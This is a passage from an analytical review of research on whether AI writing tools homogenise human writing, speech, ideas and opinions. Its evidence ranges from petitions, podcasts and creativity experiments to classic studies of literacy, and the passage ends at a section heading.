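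In scientific papers, as in Sourati's abstracts, some of the convergence began before ChatGPT. *More of the same?* (2026) measured the share of papers with passages close in meaning to passages in other recent work. In all eight searches of CORE, a large collection of research papers, that share was higher in 2025 than its 2015–2020 average. The rise came mainly from more papers having a match, not from closer matches. The largest increase coincided with the spread of LLM-assisted writing, but the study describes LLMs as the latest mechanism of an existing trend, not its origin. A second analysis compared papers with all recent work, a growing pool in which close matches would become more likely even if nobody's writing changed.

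*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) compared papers within the same journal and year, which rules out some other explanations. It found that after ChatGPT's release, AI-assisted papers from outside the United States moved closer to American scientific writing, relative to other papers. No such trend appeared before the release. The change was small, partly because the average similarity was already above 0.8.

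The interpretation is less certain than the change. The study identified AI-assisted papers by keywords. American researchers also use LLMs, and the benchmark of American writing changed as they did. If both groups were picking up ChatGPT's phrases, papers from abroad could come to resemble American ones without their writers adopting anything American.

*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (2025) compared abstracts with versions that GPT had revised, and found that the originals increasingly resembled the revisions after ChatGPT's release. This held for junior and senior authors, and for native and non-native English speakers who used GPT. In the comparison by gender, however, only men who used GPT showed a clear shift. Moving towards one style usually reduces differences between writers, but if some writers move more than others, new differences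 can appear, for instance between those who use GPT and those who don't.

### A country that got the tool later

All these studies would be stronger with a comparison group that lacked AI for a while. Change.org, the petition site mentioned earlier, provides one. It fully launched its AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October 2023, and in Australia eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* compared the change in the first three countries with the change in Australia over those weeks. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced all four countries equally, including people's use of ChatGPT outside the site.

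The researchers estimate that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions by people who had access to it, but they used that estimate only to check that people used the tool. The rise of 0.056 in average similarity is the effect on all petitions in the countries with access, so it doesn't depend on an AI detector. The effect on AI-written petitions is probably larger. If the tool wrote half the petitions, only a quarter of the pairs would consist of two AI-written petitions. If only those pairs became more alike, their similarity would have risen by about 0.22.

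As with the admissions essays, vocabulary within each petition became more varied while the petitions became more alike. Verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent in titles, where "stop" and "let" had been the most common. Independent raters found the later petitions better written and more persuasive, but they were no more likely to receive a comment or reach ten signatures.

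The main weakness of the similarity result is that it doesn't control for length. The tool added about 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, so some of the 0.056 may come from the extra words. That would still be an effect of the tool, but it wouldn't make petitions more alike in any interesting sense.

Events that affected the countries unequally could also have skewed the result. The war in Gaza, for example, began within the first week and could have prompted more petitions on one subject in some countries than in others. But the increase stayed at about 0.05 throughout the period, which a passing news story would be unlikely to produce. Trends in style had also been parallel in Australia and the other countries before the launch. The researchers added the similarity analysis after registering their plan, so it deserves slightly less confidence than the results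 on length and vocabulary.

As in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, everyone who used the tool got the same model with the same hidden prompt, so people who write their own prompts in ChatGPT might converge less.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT allowed researchers to study what happens when people lose access to it. The service was unavailable there from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. If ChatGPT was making Italian texts more alike, they should have become more varied during the ban, compared with texts from neighbouring countries, and more alike again afterwards. Researchers have used the ban to study the similarity of businesses' social media posts, software developers' output and the number of hotel reviews.

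Comparisons based on the ban could easily understate ChatGPT's effect. The ban came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when few people used it for everyday writing, and those who did could get around the block with a virtual private network. Service outages are harder to prepare for, but they usually last hours, and a writer with no urgent deadline can wait. An outage also removes only the suggestions, so the comparison would miss any writing habits people had already picked up from an LLM.

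### From academic talks to podcasts

A rise in words like "delve" in unscripted speech would suggest that people have added them to their own vocabularies, because speakers have to produce the words themselves, whereas words in written text may come straight from a chatbot.

Early evidence came from academic talks. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 presentations from machine learning conferences. Words typical of LLMs, such as "significant", became more frequent in both, though the effect on speech was only beginning. But many speakers prepare notes or a script that an LLM may have polished, so a talk can be AI-assisted writing read aloud.

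*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of change in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Because of the problem with scripts, the latest version of the study focuses on podcasts up to April 2026. The researchers kept only episodes with at least two speakers taking turns, then used a classifier to remove those that sounded scripted. The classifier was trained on human ratings based on hesitations, repetitions, corrections and filler words, and was right about 90% of the time. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of talk.

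They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a weighted blend of words that it neither favours nor avoids. The weights were chosen so that the blend matched the word's frequency before November 2022, and any later gap would estimate ChatGPT's effect. The table shows the gap for "delve", measured by the share of episodes that contain it.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
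|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. The reversal began around mid-2024, when newer models were replacing GPT-3.5 and people had started to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their expected level.

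Words come into fashion without AI too, so a rise in one word is weak evidence of its influence. A rise across many of the words ChatGPT favours is stronger evidence. Of the 36 words it favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, while only two clearly declined. When the researchers tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out then, they found almost no change. A general fashion for formal words could explain these results only if it began around the time ChatGPT came out and favoured the same words.

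Scripts may still have contributed. Episodes were filtered by their middle sections, so an episode could pass even if the host opened it by reading an introduction written by ChatGPT. "Delve" is a word one would expect in such an introduction.

The podcast data also don't show how speakers picked up the words. A host may have used ChatGPT, read an article that someone wrote with it, or copied a guest. Dehghani, who oversaw the study of Reddit stories and abstracts, told Axios that even people who don't use AI start writing more like LLMs because they get used to their predictable style. The podcast results fit that account, but the data don't record which speakers used AI.

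An experiment with 496 people tested whether they would pick up words directly from a chatbot. Participants played a picture-guessing game by text with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". In their spoken descriptions during the game, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17%. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures without the chatbot, and still used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

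The synonyms were randomly assigned, so an existing preference for those words can't explain the result. Neither can a script, because participants described the pictures on the spot. But people also pick up each other's words in conversation, and the experiment has no human partner for comparison. Yakura and colleagues consider the effect similar in size to the one other researchers have found between people. A chatbot would differ from a human partner in that millions of people talk to the same chatbot.

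### Why spreading words need not reduce variety

A group's speech can become more varied when a rare word becomes more common. Suppose that 70% of speakers say "explore", 28% say "examine" and 2% say "delve". Two randomly chosen speakers use the same word 57% of the time. If "delve" doubles to 4%, taking one percentage point from each of the others, that figure falls to 55%. Variety would start to shrink only if "delve" became common enough to displace the alternatives.

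In the podcasts, words that ChatGPT avoids did not become less common, so speakers seem to have added the words it favours without giving up other words. Avoiding "delve" after 2024 could even have made speakers differ more, if some dropped the word and others kept it. Measuring homogenisation in speech would require comparing speakers' whole vocabularies or the ideas they express. Podcast transcripts would allow both comparisons if researchers tracked who was speaking and matched the conversations by topic and length.

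## Whether the effects outlast the use of AI

Most of the similarity described so far appeared while people were using AI, or in published text that AI may have helped to write. This may show only that people copied from the same source, so the claim that AI makes people *think* alike depends on the similarity continuing after they stop using it.

An effect that clearly persists after people stop using AI may reflect only a small change in them. In Yakura and colleagues' picture-guessing game, the people who kept using the chatbot's words had learned to prefer some synonyms, which is much less than learning to reason alike. Even if no effect persists, AI may have influenced people's thinking while they were using it.

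### Five days with ChatGPT, then a month without

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 61 students at one university two creative tasks a day for a week. Students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an object such as a pen, and unlimited time to propose new features for a product such as virtual-reality glasses. Everyone worked alone on day 1. From day 2 to day 6, 31 randomly chosen students used GPT-4 while the other 30 continued alone. Everyone worked alone again on day 7, and about a month later they listed uses for a sponge. The analysis includes all 61 students throughout, so apparently nobody dropped out.

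The table shows the average cosine similarity between answers in each group. The gaps for days 2 to 6 are averages, calculated before rounding.

| Task and day | Never had ChatGPT | ChatGPT group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses, day 1 (no AI) | 0.36 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Uses, days 2–6 (ChatGPT group has AI) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Uses, day 7 (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Uses, a month later (no AI) | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
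| Product, day 1 (no AI) | 0.59 | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Product, days 2–6 (ChatGPT group has AI) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Product, day 7 (no AI) | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

A month after they stopped using ChatGPT, the former users' answers were still more alike than the other group's by 0.06, a little under half of the gap during use. Liu and colleagues report p ≤ 0.001 for this difference. Raters gave the ChatGPT group much higher scores for novelty and usefulness while they had the chatbot, but this advantage mostly disappeared once they stopped using it.

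The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the test appears to treat the 465 pairs among 31 students as independent. The timing is also odd, because a carry-over should be strongest just after people stop using ChatGPT, but the gap was twice as large after a month as on day 7. The choice of object may matter, since similarity among the students without ChatGPT ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 from day to day. The test a month later used only one object, a sponge, so it's hard to know how much of the 0.06 gap is specific to that object.

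Two further measures give mixed support. The former users' answers shared more identical strings of characters on day 7 and a month later. Liu and colleagues also plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map and measured the area that each group covered. For the list of uses, the areas were the same on day 7 (0.22), and the ChatGPT group's was smaller a month later (0.15 compared with 0.23). But on the product task, the ChatGPT group's answers were more spread out by standard deviation on every day of the experiment, even when the other measures showed strong convergence. The maps are probably too distorted to be strong evidence either way.

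Longer answers could explain part of the result. In the sponge task, the former ChatGPT users' answers covered 5.39 categories of use on average, compared with 4.27 for the other students. If they covered more categories by writing more, the extra length alone would raise both the similarity score and the count of shared strings. The students were also free to use ChatGPT during the intervening weeks, and those who had just used it for five days may have done so more than the others. The gap after a month would then partly reflect recent use.

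### Ideas or strategies

Two of the researchers behind the two-assistant experiment had earlier tested whether effects last after people stop using AI, with many more participants but a much shorter exposure. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024), 460 people listed creative uses for everyday objects in three two-minute rounds. One group had no help, another saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies for finding uses, which GPT-4o based on a brainstorming technique called SCAMPER. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and listed uses for a new object without help.

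Seeing ready-made ideas had no clear lasting effect. In the final round, people who had seen them came up with ideas about as original as those of people who had never had AI help, and each person's list was about as varied. People who had seen strategies came up with less original ideas than the group without AI (p = 0.009), and each person's list was less varied (p = 0.017).

Kumar and colleagues call this persistent homogenisation, but the second result is about how varied each person's own ideas were. To measure diversity across people, they drew seven ideas at random from a group, calculated how far apart the ideas were, and repeated this 150 times. The strategy group's ideas were more alike on this measure too, but the paper gives no p-value for the comparison. More draws would narrow the margin of error without adding any participants, so the number of draws is little evidence that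 the result is reliable.

The two AI groups did not differ significantly from each other in the final round, either in originality (p = 0.126) or in the variety of each person's list (p = 0.348). The data therefore don't establish that strategies have a lasting effect and ideas don't.

The null result for the ideas group is also weaker evidence against a lasting effect than it appears, because these people seem to have largely ignored GPT-4o. They submitted nearly two fewer ideas per round than it showed them, and their ideas scored almost half a point lower for originality than GPT-4o's on a five-point scale. Even with the suggestions on screen, their ideas as a group were no more alike than those of people working alone, so there was no apparent convergence that could have persisted. Liu's students converged strongly while they had ChatGPT, which makes their experiment the better test of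 whether convergence persists, despite its size.

The 2026 meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer also found that homogenisation carried over into new creative tasks given to people after they had worked with AI. In comments reported by Dolan, the researchers call this a possible "rub-off" effect and describe the evidence as preliminary, since few studies have tested it. Those studies probably include Liu's and Kumar's experiments. If so, the pooled result summarises the same evidence rather than replicating it.

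### Opinions after biased autocomplete

Experiments on opinions test more directly whether the person has changed, because they ask people what they think after they finish writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), the social media experiment mentioned earlier, some participants wrote with an assistant that favoured social media and others with one that criticised it. In a survey afterwards, people who had used neither assistant were evenly balanced, with 33% saying that social media was not good for society. Among those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that it was good. If about a third of the people who had used neither assistant also said it was good, the favourable assistant raised that share by roughly 12 percentage points.

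People's posts were more positive at the start and more critical towards the end whether or not they used the assistant, so the assistant didn't simply take over the argument.

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues extended this work to political questions in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). In a survey after the task, people's attitudes "converged toward the AI's position", according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*.

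Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that autocomplete changed opinions more than pre-written arguments did, so reading the AI's arguments doesn't seem to fully explain the shift. The researchers think autocomplete had more effect because users effectively write the biased view themselves, which psychologists already knew could change a person's attitude. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

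However, as with the AI-edited essays, people can move in the same direction without becoming more alike. Suppose that five people rate a policy 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and that an AI argues for a 7. If everyone moves up by 0.75, the average rises from 4 to 4.75, but people disagree as much as before. If everyone instead moves a quarter of the way towards 7, the average again rises to 4.75, but the ratings run from 3.25 to 6.25 and their variance falls by 44%. If only the people who already agreed with the AI moved, the spread would increase.

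The figures from these experiments are differences between groups, so they show that people's views shifted but not whether those views became more alike. In the social media experiment, the two assistants also pushed people in opposite directions, which would tend to make their users' views differ more. A whole population would converge only if most people used models with the same leaning, which is the possibility that worries Naaman in the Science News report.

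*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* suggests that AI can influence people without their writing anything, at least for quick visual judgements. Participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. Interacting with the AI also made their own judgements more biased, which is again a movement towards one position.

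It is less certain how long the changes in opinion last. In a Chinese-language newspaper report that draws on a *Nature* feature, Liu (2026, *AI与人*) writes that the effect of biased autocomplete still showed in a survey some weeks later. But the report seems to merge the social media experiment with the later one on political issues, and it gives no figures. A survey given right after the writing task shows that the influence reaches beyond the text, but it can't show whether the change in opinion lasts more than a few minutes.

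### When an agent makes the choice

People's choices can also converge with no change in anyone's thinking. An AI agent is a system that acts for its user, for example by choosing a film or buying a product instead of just recommending one. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared real choices from the social media behaviour of 1,000 Facebook users with choices made by two kinds of agent, a generic one and one personalised to the user. A controlled experiment accompanied this field study. The agents moved choices towards popular, conventional options and narrowed the range each person explored.

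A generic agent that favours popular options gives everyone much the same thing, so differences between people shrink. A personalised agent can preserve those differences but may narrow each person's range even further, because it keeps picking that person's most likely choice. Someone who listens to jazz 60% of the time, folk 30% and metal 10% might get jazz every evening. Her choices would still differ from those of a neighbour whose agent always plays metal, but both would hear less variety than before. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, Sandra Matz, one of the researchers, describes this as AI playing it safe within a user's preferences.

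More broadly, the study warns that what agents choose can change who people become. This is plausible, since someone who never hears folk music may lose the taste for it. But comparing people's own choices with an agent's can't test this. A researcher would have to switch the agents off after some months and see whether people returned to their old range of choices.

### Memory, strategy or lost practice

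If Liu's result is real, the simplest explanation is that former users remember what ChatGPT suggested, which would be a form of the fixation described earlier. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people unwittingly borrowed from examples even after being told not to. But such memories should fade, and they should matter most when the new task resembles the old one. Liu's students converged more after a month than after a day, even though they were given a different object. Memory could still be responsible if they remembered something general, such as ChatGPT's tendency to suggest turning objects into art or garden tools.

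At that point, the explanation is close to that of a learned strategy. Former users may have learned a method for finding ideas and kept using it, even on new objects. Kumar's strategy group fits this explanation best. The group's final ideas also tended to resemble the ones they had produced earlier with help, as expected if they were reusing the same few methods, though that result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

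Even so, the strategy group's results have other possible explanations. Reading and applying the strategies was demanding, and the group produced fewer ideas in the assisted rounds, so they may have been tired by the end. Since SCAMPER is a published technique, a page from a textbook might have had the same effect as GPT-4o. People can also get stuck on their own methods. The same article on idea diversity cites a finding that people whose ideas have succeeded before propose less diverse ones afterward, because they return to the features that worked.

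The remaining explanation is that people who let AI do the work miss out on practice. In *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, Gupta and Shabista (2026) draw a parallel with satellite navigation and propose ways to test whether the ability to come up with ideas declines similarly. The best evidence that AI can deprive people of practice comes from schoolwork. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which high school students practised a new mathematical concept. Compared with students who had no AI, those whose AI tool could solve the problems for them did better during practice but worse on a later test without it.

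In another study, reported in The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine*, people answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. One group used AI, while the control group had a sidebar of general test tips, so both groups faced a similar change when the unaided test began. On that test, the people who had used AI got fewer questions right and skipped more, which the researchers interpret as a loss of persistence. The researchers had found the same pattern with mathematics.

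Giving up early could make people's ideas more similar as well as worsen their performance, because they may write down only the first ideas that come to mind, which tend to occur to everybody. If this had happened in Liu's experiment, the former ChatGPT users should have had fewer kinds of ideas and less novel ones. Instead, they covered more categories in the sponge task, and one of the paper's two tables of results shows that their ideas were significantly more novel at that point (p = 0.038), although the text describes the groups as equal.

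Lost practice also doesn't explain the results of Kumar's second experiment well. In it, 640 people tried word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "shelf", "log" and "worm" (the answer is "book"). People who had received the answers from GPT-4o had the least practice, yet they later did about as well on new puzzles as people who had never had help. Those who had received only hints did 10.6 percentage points worse (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6). However, missing three one-minute puzzles is a very small loss of practice, so this isn't strong evidence about someone who relies on AI for years.

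*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* proposes a more specific loss, in which routine AI use shifts people's mental effort from judging whether an idea is original to managing the AI. Liu's data allow a rough check, because the students also picked their own most creative idea each day. On day 7, the former ChatGPT users were about as good at this as the other students (p = 0.84). But a week is a short time to lose such a skill, and with 61 people the test could easily have missed a moderate decline.

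How people use AI may matter more than whether they use it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations from two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 people. Those who explained their thinking to the AI tended to do better afterwards without it, and those who asked directly for solutions tended to do worse. The direction of cause is unclear, since people who find a game hard have more reason to ask for the solution.

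A more decisive test would compare each former user's unaided ideas with the suggestions that person had seen, as Doshi and Hauser did for stories written with AI. If memory is responsible, the ideas should be closer to those suggestions than to the ones other people saw. If former users have learned a strategy, they should produce the same *kinds* of idea for unrelated objects, including objects the AI never mentioned. If they have lost practice, they should drift towards the ideas that people without AI most often think of first, which may be unrelated to the AI's suggestions.

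## What writing does to expression and ideas without AI

In nearly all of these experiments, people working without AI wrote their ideas down, and writing is itself a technology that may shape ideas. Scholars since Plato have argued about how writing affects thought. Most asked whether it makes people more logical, not whether it makes them more alike, so their evidence bears only indirectly on homogenisation.

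### The claim that writing changed thought

The best-known modern version of the claim is in *The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963). They argue that where nobody writes, a group's knowledge survives only in memory and conversation, and people gradually forget or adjust whatever no longer fits the present. Around 1900, the Gonja of northern Ghana said that the founder of their state had seven sons, one for each division whose chief could become ruler of the state. Sixty years later, after two of those divisions had disappeared, the Gonja said that he had five sons. Without a record of the earlier story, they had no reason to notice the change.

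Writing makes such changes visible. According to Goody and Watt, once the Greeks had written down their traditions, many readers noticed contradictions and became more critical of what they had heard about the gods, the universe and the past. They also think formal logic depends on writing, partly because they doubt anyone could compose or fully follow the arguments of Plato's *Republic* by ear. In *The Alphabetic Mind*, Havelock (1986) similarly argues that the Greek alphabet transformed what people could think in Greek within three or four centuries. Ong's *Orality and Literacy* extends the argument to print and electronic media.

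Olson calls this the literacy hypothesis. It is hard to test historically, because Greek society changed in many other ways while writing spread. Goody and Watt concede that, outside the writing of history, writing's role in these changes is largely a matter of inference.

### Literate people who had never been to school

Psychologists have tried to test the hypothesis on living people, but Scribner and Cole objected in *Literacy without Schooling* (1978) that the earlier studies had confused literacy with schooling. In Senegal in the 1960s, for example, Greenfield found that Wolof children who went to school could sort pictures in several ways and explain their choices, while children who had never been to school found this difficult. She linked the difference to written language, but the schoolchildren had learned much more than reading and writing.

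The Vai of Liberia offered a way to separate the two. They had invented a script for their language about 150 years earlier, and people usually learned it from a friend or relative to write letters. LCHC's *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by the researchers' own laboratory, reports that about 20% of the Vai were literate in this script. Another 16% had some literacy in Arabic, mostly for reading the Qur'an, and only 6% were literate in English, which they had learned at school.

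Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults. People with more years of schooling did better, but knowing the Vai script made no significant difference, even on the kinds of sorting and reasoning tasks that earlier researchers had used as evidence for the effects of writing. The Vai had chosen whether to learn the script, and those who learned it were probably more able or ambitious than average. That should have given them an advantage even if literacy had no effect, so the lack of a significant advantage is strong evidence against a large general benefit from literacy.

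The researchers then designed tasks around how people used the script, and found differences. The script leaves no spaces between words, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. Advanced readers understood recorded sentences broken into syllables better than anyone else did, but readers had no advantage when the sentences were broken into whole words.

In another task, people learned a simple board game and explained it twice, once face to face and once by dictating a letter to someone far away. Men who knew the script gave much more information in both versions. They also almost always began by saying what kind of game it was, just as Vai letters begin with their subject. Both explanations were spoken, so a convention of writing had apparently carried over into speech. Researchers have looked for a similar carryover in former ChatGPT users.

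As with the spread of "delve", though, a shared convention doesn't necessarily make people more alike. Suppose 95% of the literate men used this opening. Two of them would match on this feature 91% of the time. If half of those who couldn't read used it, two of them would match 50% of the time. But if only 5% of them used it, they would also match 91% of the time, because nearly all of them would leave it out. The article does not give the rate for people who couldn't read.

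The claim that literacy alone makes people think abstractly now has little support. The Vai results support a narrower claim, that people improve at what they practise in writing and at closely related tasks. They don't rule out larger effects where people use writing for more purposes. The Vai wrote letters, accounts and a few family histories, whereas Goody and Watt were concerned with societies that had accumulated written arguments over centuries. The 1993 article *Does reading make you smarter?* argues that extreme interpretations of Scribner and Cole's work seem to have stifled research on the question.

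Even if the literacy hypothesis is right, we can infer little from it about whether typing affected the results of the AI experiments. The participants could all read and write, and speaking for ten minutes would not undo the effects of years of literacy. The relevant effects are those that come from writing at the time, rather than from having learned to write.

### Modality, device and channel

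In *How communication mediums shape the message*, Oba and Berger (2023) review research on these more immediate effects and distinguish between modality, device and channel, which people often treat as one thing. The modality is how someone produces the words, usually by speaking or writing. The device is the equipment, such as a phone or a computer. The channel is how the words reach their audience, such as through a phone call or an email.

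It might seem that speech is immediate and writing is slow, but the table shows that each modality can be either.

| | Reply expected at once | Reply can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | Phone call | Voicemail |
| Writing | Instant messaging | Email |

Synchrony, the expectation of a quick reply, is therefore a property of the channel. An experiment that compares phone calls with emails changes both modality and synchrony, so it can't show which one caused a difference. Typing to a chatbot is unusual because the reply comes within seconds, as in instant messaging, but nobody is waiting for the user's next message. The user has as much time to think as when writing an email.

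Oba and Berger argue that modality, device and channel all affect what people say in the same two ways. One is by changing deliberation, or how carefully people consider what to say and how to say it. Writing is slower than speaking, so it leaves more time to think, and it is easier to revise. A writer who has used "amazing" twice can replace one, whereas someone leaving a voicemail has to re-record the whole message. The device also matters, because typing on a phone takes more effort than typing on a computer and leaves less attention for the content.

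The other is audience salience, or how aware people are of whoever will read or hear them. People usually speak *to* someone, so speaking brings a listener to mind, even when they are talking to a virtual assistant. Oba and Berger suggest that someone who would type "anti-dandruff shampoo" into a search engine might ask aloud for a shampoo that gives hair volume. Many of their examples, including this one, are predictions and not findings.

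### Written lists and spoken lists

Horowitz and Newman found in the 1960s that people produce more material when they speak than when they write, but more material doesn't necessarily mean more ideas. In *Interaction effect of response medium and working memory capacity* (2015), Hao, Yuan and colleagues asked 90 Chinese students to list unusual uses for a brick and a chopstick, with ten minutes for each. Half wrote on paper and half spoke into a recorder. Writers averaged 17.64 ideas per object, compared with 15.00 for speakers, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations.

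Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Writers could look back at their lists, but speakers had to remember what they had already said. If remembering took up most of the speakers' working memory, a larger working memory should have helped only the writers, which is what happened.

| Average number of ideas | Higher working memory | Lower working memory |
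|---|---|---|
| Writing | 20.30 | 15.11 |
| Speaking | 14.85 | 15.10 |

Speakers also found it harder to report their ideas, rating the effort at 3.33 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.07 for writers. Statistically, these ratings accounted for the whole effect of speaking versus writing on the number of ideas. But the students rated the effort after the task, so those who had run out of ideas may have rated it higher for that reason.

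*A new approach to enhance group ideation*, a doctoral dissertation (Jung, 2003), studied electronic brainstorming, in which a computer collects a group's ideas so that members can read and build on them. People who entered their ideas by speech recognition performed nearly twice as well as people who typed them.

These results may not conflict. Jung's speakers had a written record on the screen, so they could speak quickly without having to remember everything, whereas Hao's speakers had no record. Speed also mattered less in Hao's experiment, where even the writers produced only one idea every 34 seconds. The written record, rather than the act of writing, may help people come up with ideas. Giving some speakers a live transcript and others none would test this.

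### What people mention and how strongly they put it

Whether people write or speak can also change what they choose to talk about. Berger and Iyengar (2013), in *Communication Channels and Word of Mouth*, combined laboratory experiments with data on almost 20,000 everyday conversations and found that people mentioned more interesting products and brands in writing than in speech. They attribute this to asynchrony, which gives people time to think of something better than the first thing that comes to mind. In Oba and Berger's terms, this is an effect of the channel. It might also occur in a prepared voicemail but not in a rapid exchange of text messages.

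Writing also seems to make people express less emotion. In *Expression Modalities*, Berger, Rocklage and Packard asked 172 people to give their opinion of a restaurant they liked or disliked, either by typing or by speaking into a microphone. They scored each description by its most emotional word, using a list of 1,541 words that other people had rated from 0 to 9. Speakers averaged 5.50 and writers 5.06, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. In the negative descriptions, speakers used words like "nasty" and "awful", while writers preferred "lousy" and "mediocre".

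In another experiment, 204 people each described one restaurant aloud and another in writing. The researchers asked about half of them to think for a few moments before they began.

| Average emotionality | No extra instruction | Asked to think first |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 6.43 | 6.04 |
| Writing | 5.97 | 6.10 |

Thinking first brought speakers down to about the same level as writers. It made no clear difference to the writers, who had probably been thinking about their words anyway. Deliberation seems to explain much of the gap, and speakers can also deliberate if given time. The evidence is not very strong, because the drop among speakers was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050).

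Length could explain part of the difference between speech and writing. Berger and colleagues scored each description by its most emotional word, partly to avoid problems with length. But people usually say more than they write, and a longer description has more chances to include a very emotional word. When the researchers controlled for word count in the experiment with 172 people, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.082). In a smaller experiment, however, independent raters also judged the written descriptions to be less emotional (4.10 versus 4.43 on a seven-point scale).

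### Whether writing makes people more alike

These averages don't show whether people become more alike when they write, because everyone could change by the same amount. The number of ideas is at best a rough measure of how widely one person's ideas range, since 17 uses for a brick could all be in building. Modi Jain and Wang also compared speaking with typing, but in debates with an AI. Claims about whether writing alone narrows or widens the differences between people therefore still rest mostly on argument rather than data.

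Writing may make people's expression more alike because it gives them time to follow conventions. Oba and Berger predict but don't test that more deliberation leads to more "normative" content, which presumably means content closer to what readers expect. Written arguments more often have a formal structure than spoken ones, with topic sentences and supporting evidence. Speech contains more first-person pronouns and first-hand experiences than writing does, and people's experiences probably differ more than their general opinions do.

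Writing also completely removes some differences between people. The linguist Dwight Bolinger, quoted in Language Log's *On the difference between writing and speaking*, compares going from speech to writing with coming out of the narrow end of a funnel, because writing loses gesture and other expressive features of a living speaker. Researchers usually analyse speech from transcripts, which also lose most of these features, so comparing transcripts with written texts can't detect this narrowing.

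Revision made the stories in the all-human chains more alike, but it moved the students' essays about self-driving cars in many different directions. The students received individual comments from an expert, whereas the people revising stories all had the same prompt. Revision may therefore make texts more alike mainly when everyone revises towards the same target.

Writing may widen the range of what people say because it gives them time to pass over the obvious answer. Speakers often say whatever comes to mind first, which is often what comes to other people's minds too. Berger and Iyengar's result fits this argument, but more interesting topics are not always more varied. Having time to choose will make people's topics more varied if they are interested in different things, but less varied if nearly everyone is interested in the same new phone.

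Goody and Watt's history also gives some support to the view that writing widens the range of ideas. Greek readers who noticed contradictions in their traditions proposed many individual solutions and wrote them down for others to examine. In an extract in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody argues that oral communication tends to absorb an individual's achievement into shared custom. A written text preserves that achievement and makes it easier to build on or dispute.

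But a text can also hold its readers to one version. Goody and Watt cite the historian Felix Jacoby, who observed that once the early history of Athens was written down, no later historian of the city could remove Kekrops as its first king. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a written text gives everyone the same answer, however often they question it, while a speaker can suit the words to the listener. Both examples concern reading a shared text, not writing one's own. A chatbot responds to each user's questions, but its answers to different people are often so similar that Socrates' complaint still partly applies.

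Hao and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of writing on differences between people. They counted an idea as original if at most 5% of the 90 students (four people) gave it. If writing had pushed people towards the same ideas, writers should have produced fewer original ideas than speakers, but originality did not differ significantly between them.

This is only weak evidence that writing leaves diversity unchanged. With 45 students in each group, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The measure is also crude, because an idea shared by five students counts the same as one shared by all 90. The researchers judged rarity across both groups together, so four writers could all get credit for the same idea if no speaker had it.

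The same lists would allow a better test. A researcher could compare how often both people in a pair had the same idea, across the 990 pairs of writers and the 990 pairs of speakers. Each person should contribute the same number of ideas, because longer lists have more chances to overlap. Comparing the ideas themselves, with synonyms grouped as Hao's team had already done, would also avoid relying on embeddings, which could make spoken answers look alike merely because they share hesitations and filler words.

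## Talking and typing to the same AI

Hao's students spoke or wrote on their own, but Modi Jain and Wang studied people who spoke or typed to an AI that replied. In a March 2026 article, they argue that the "homogenization of thought" often blamed on generative AI partly reflects the medium people use to interact with it.

### 957 debates with an AI opponent

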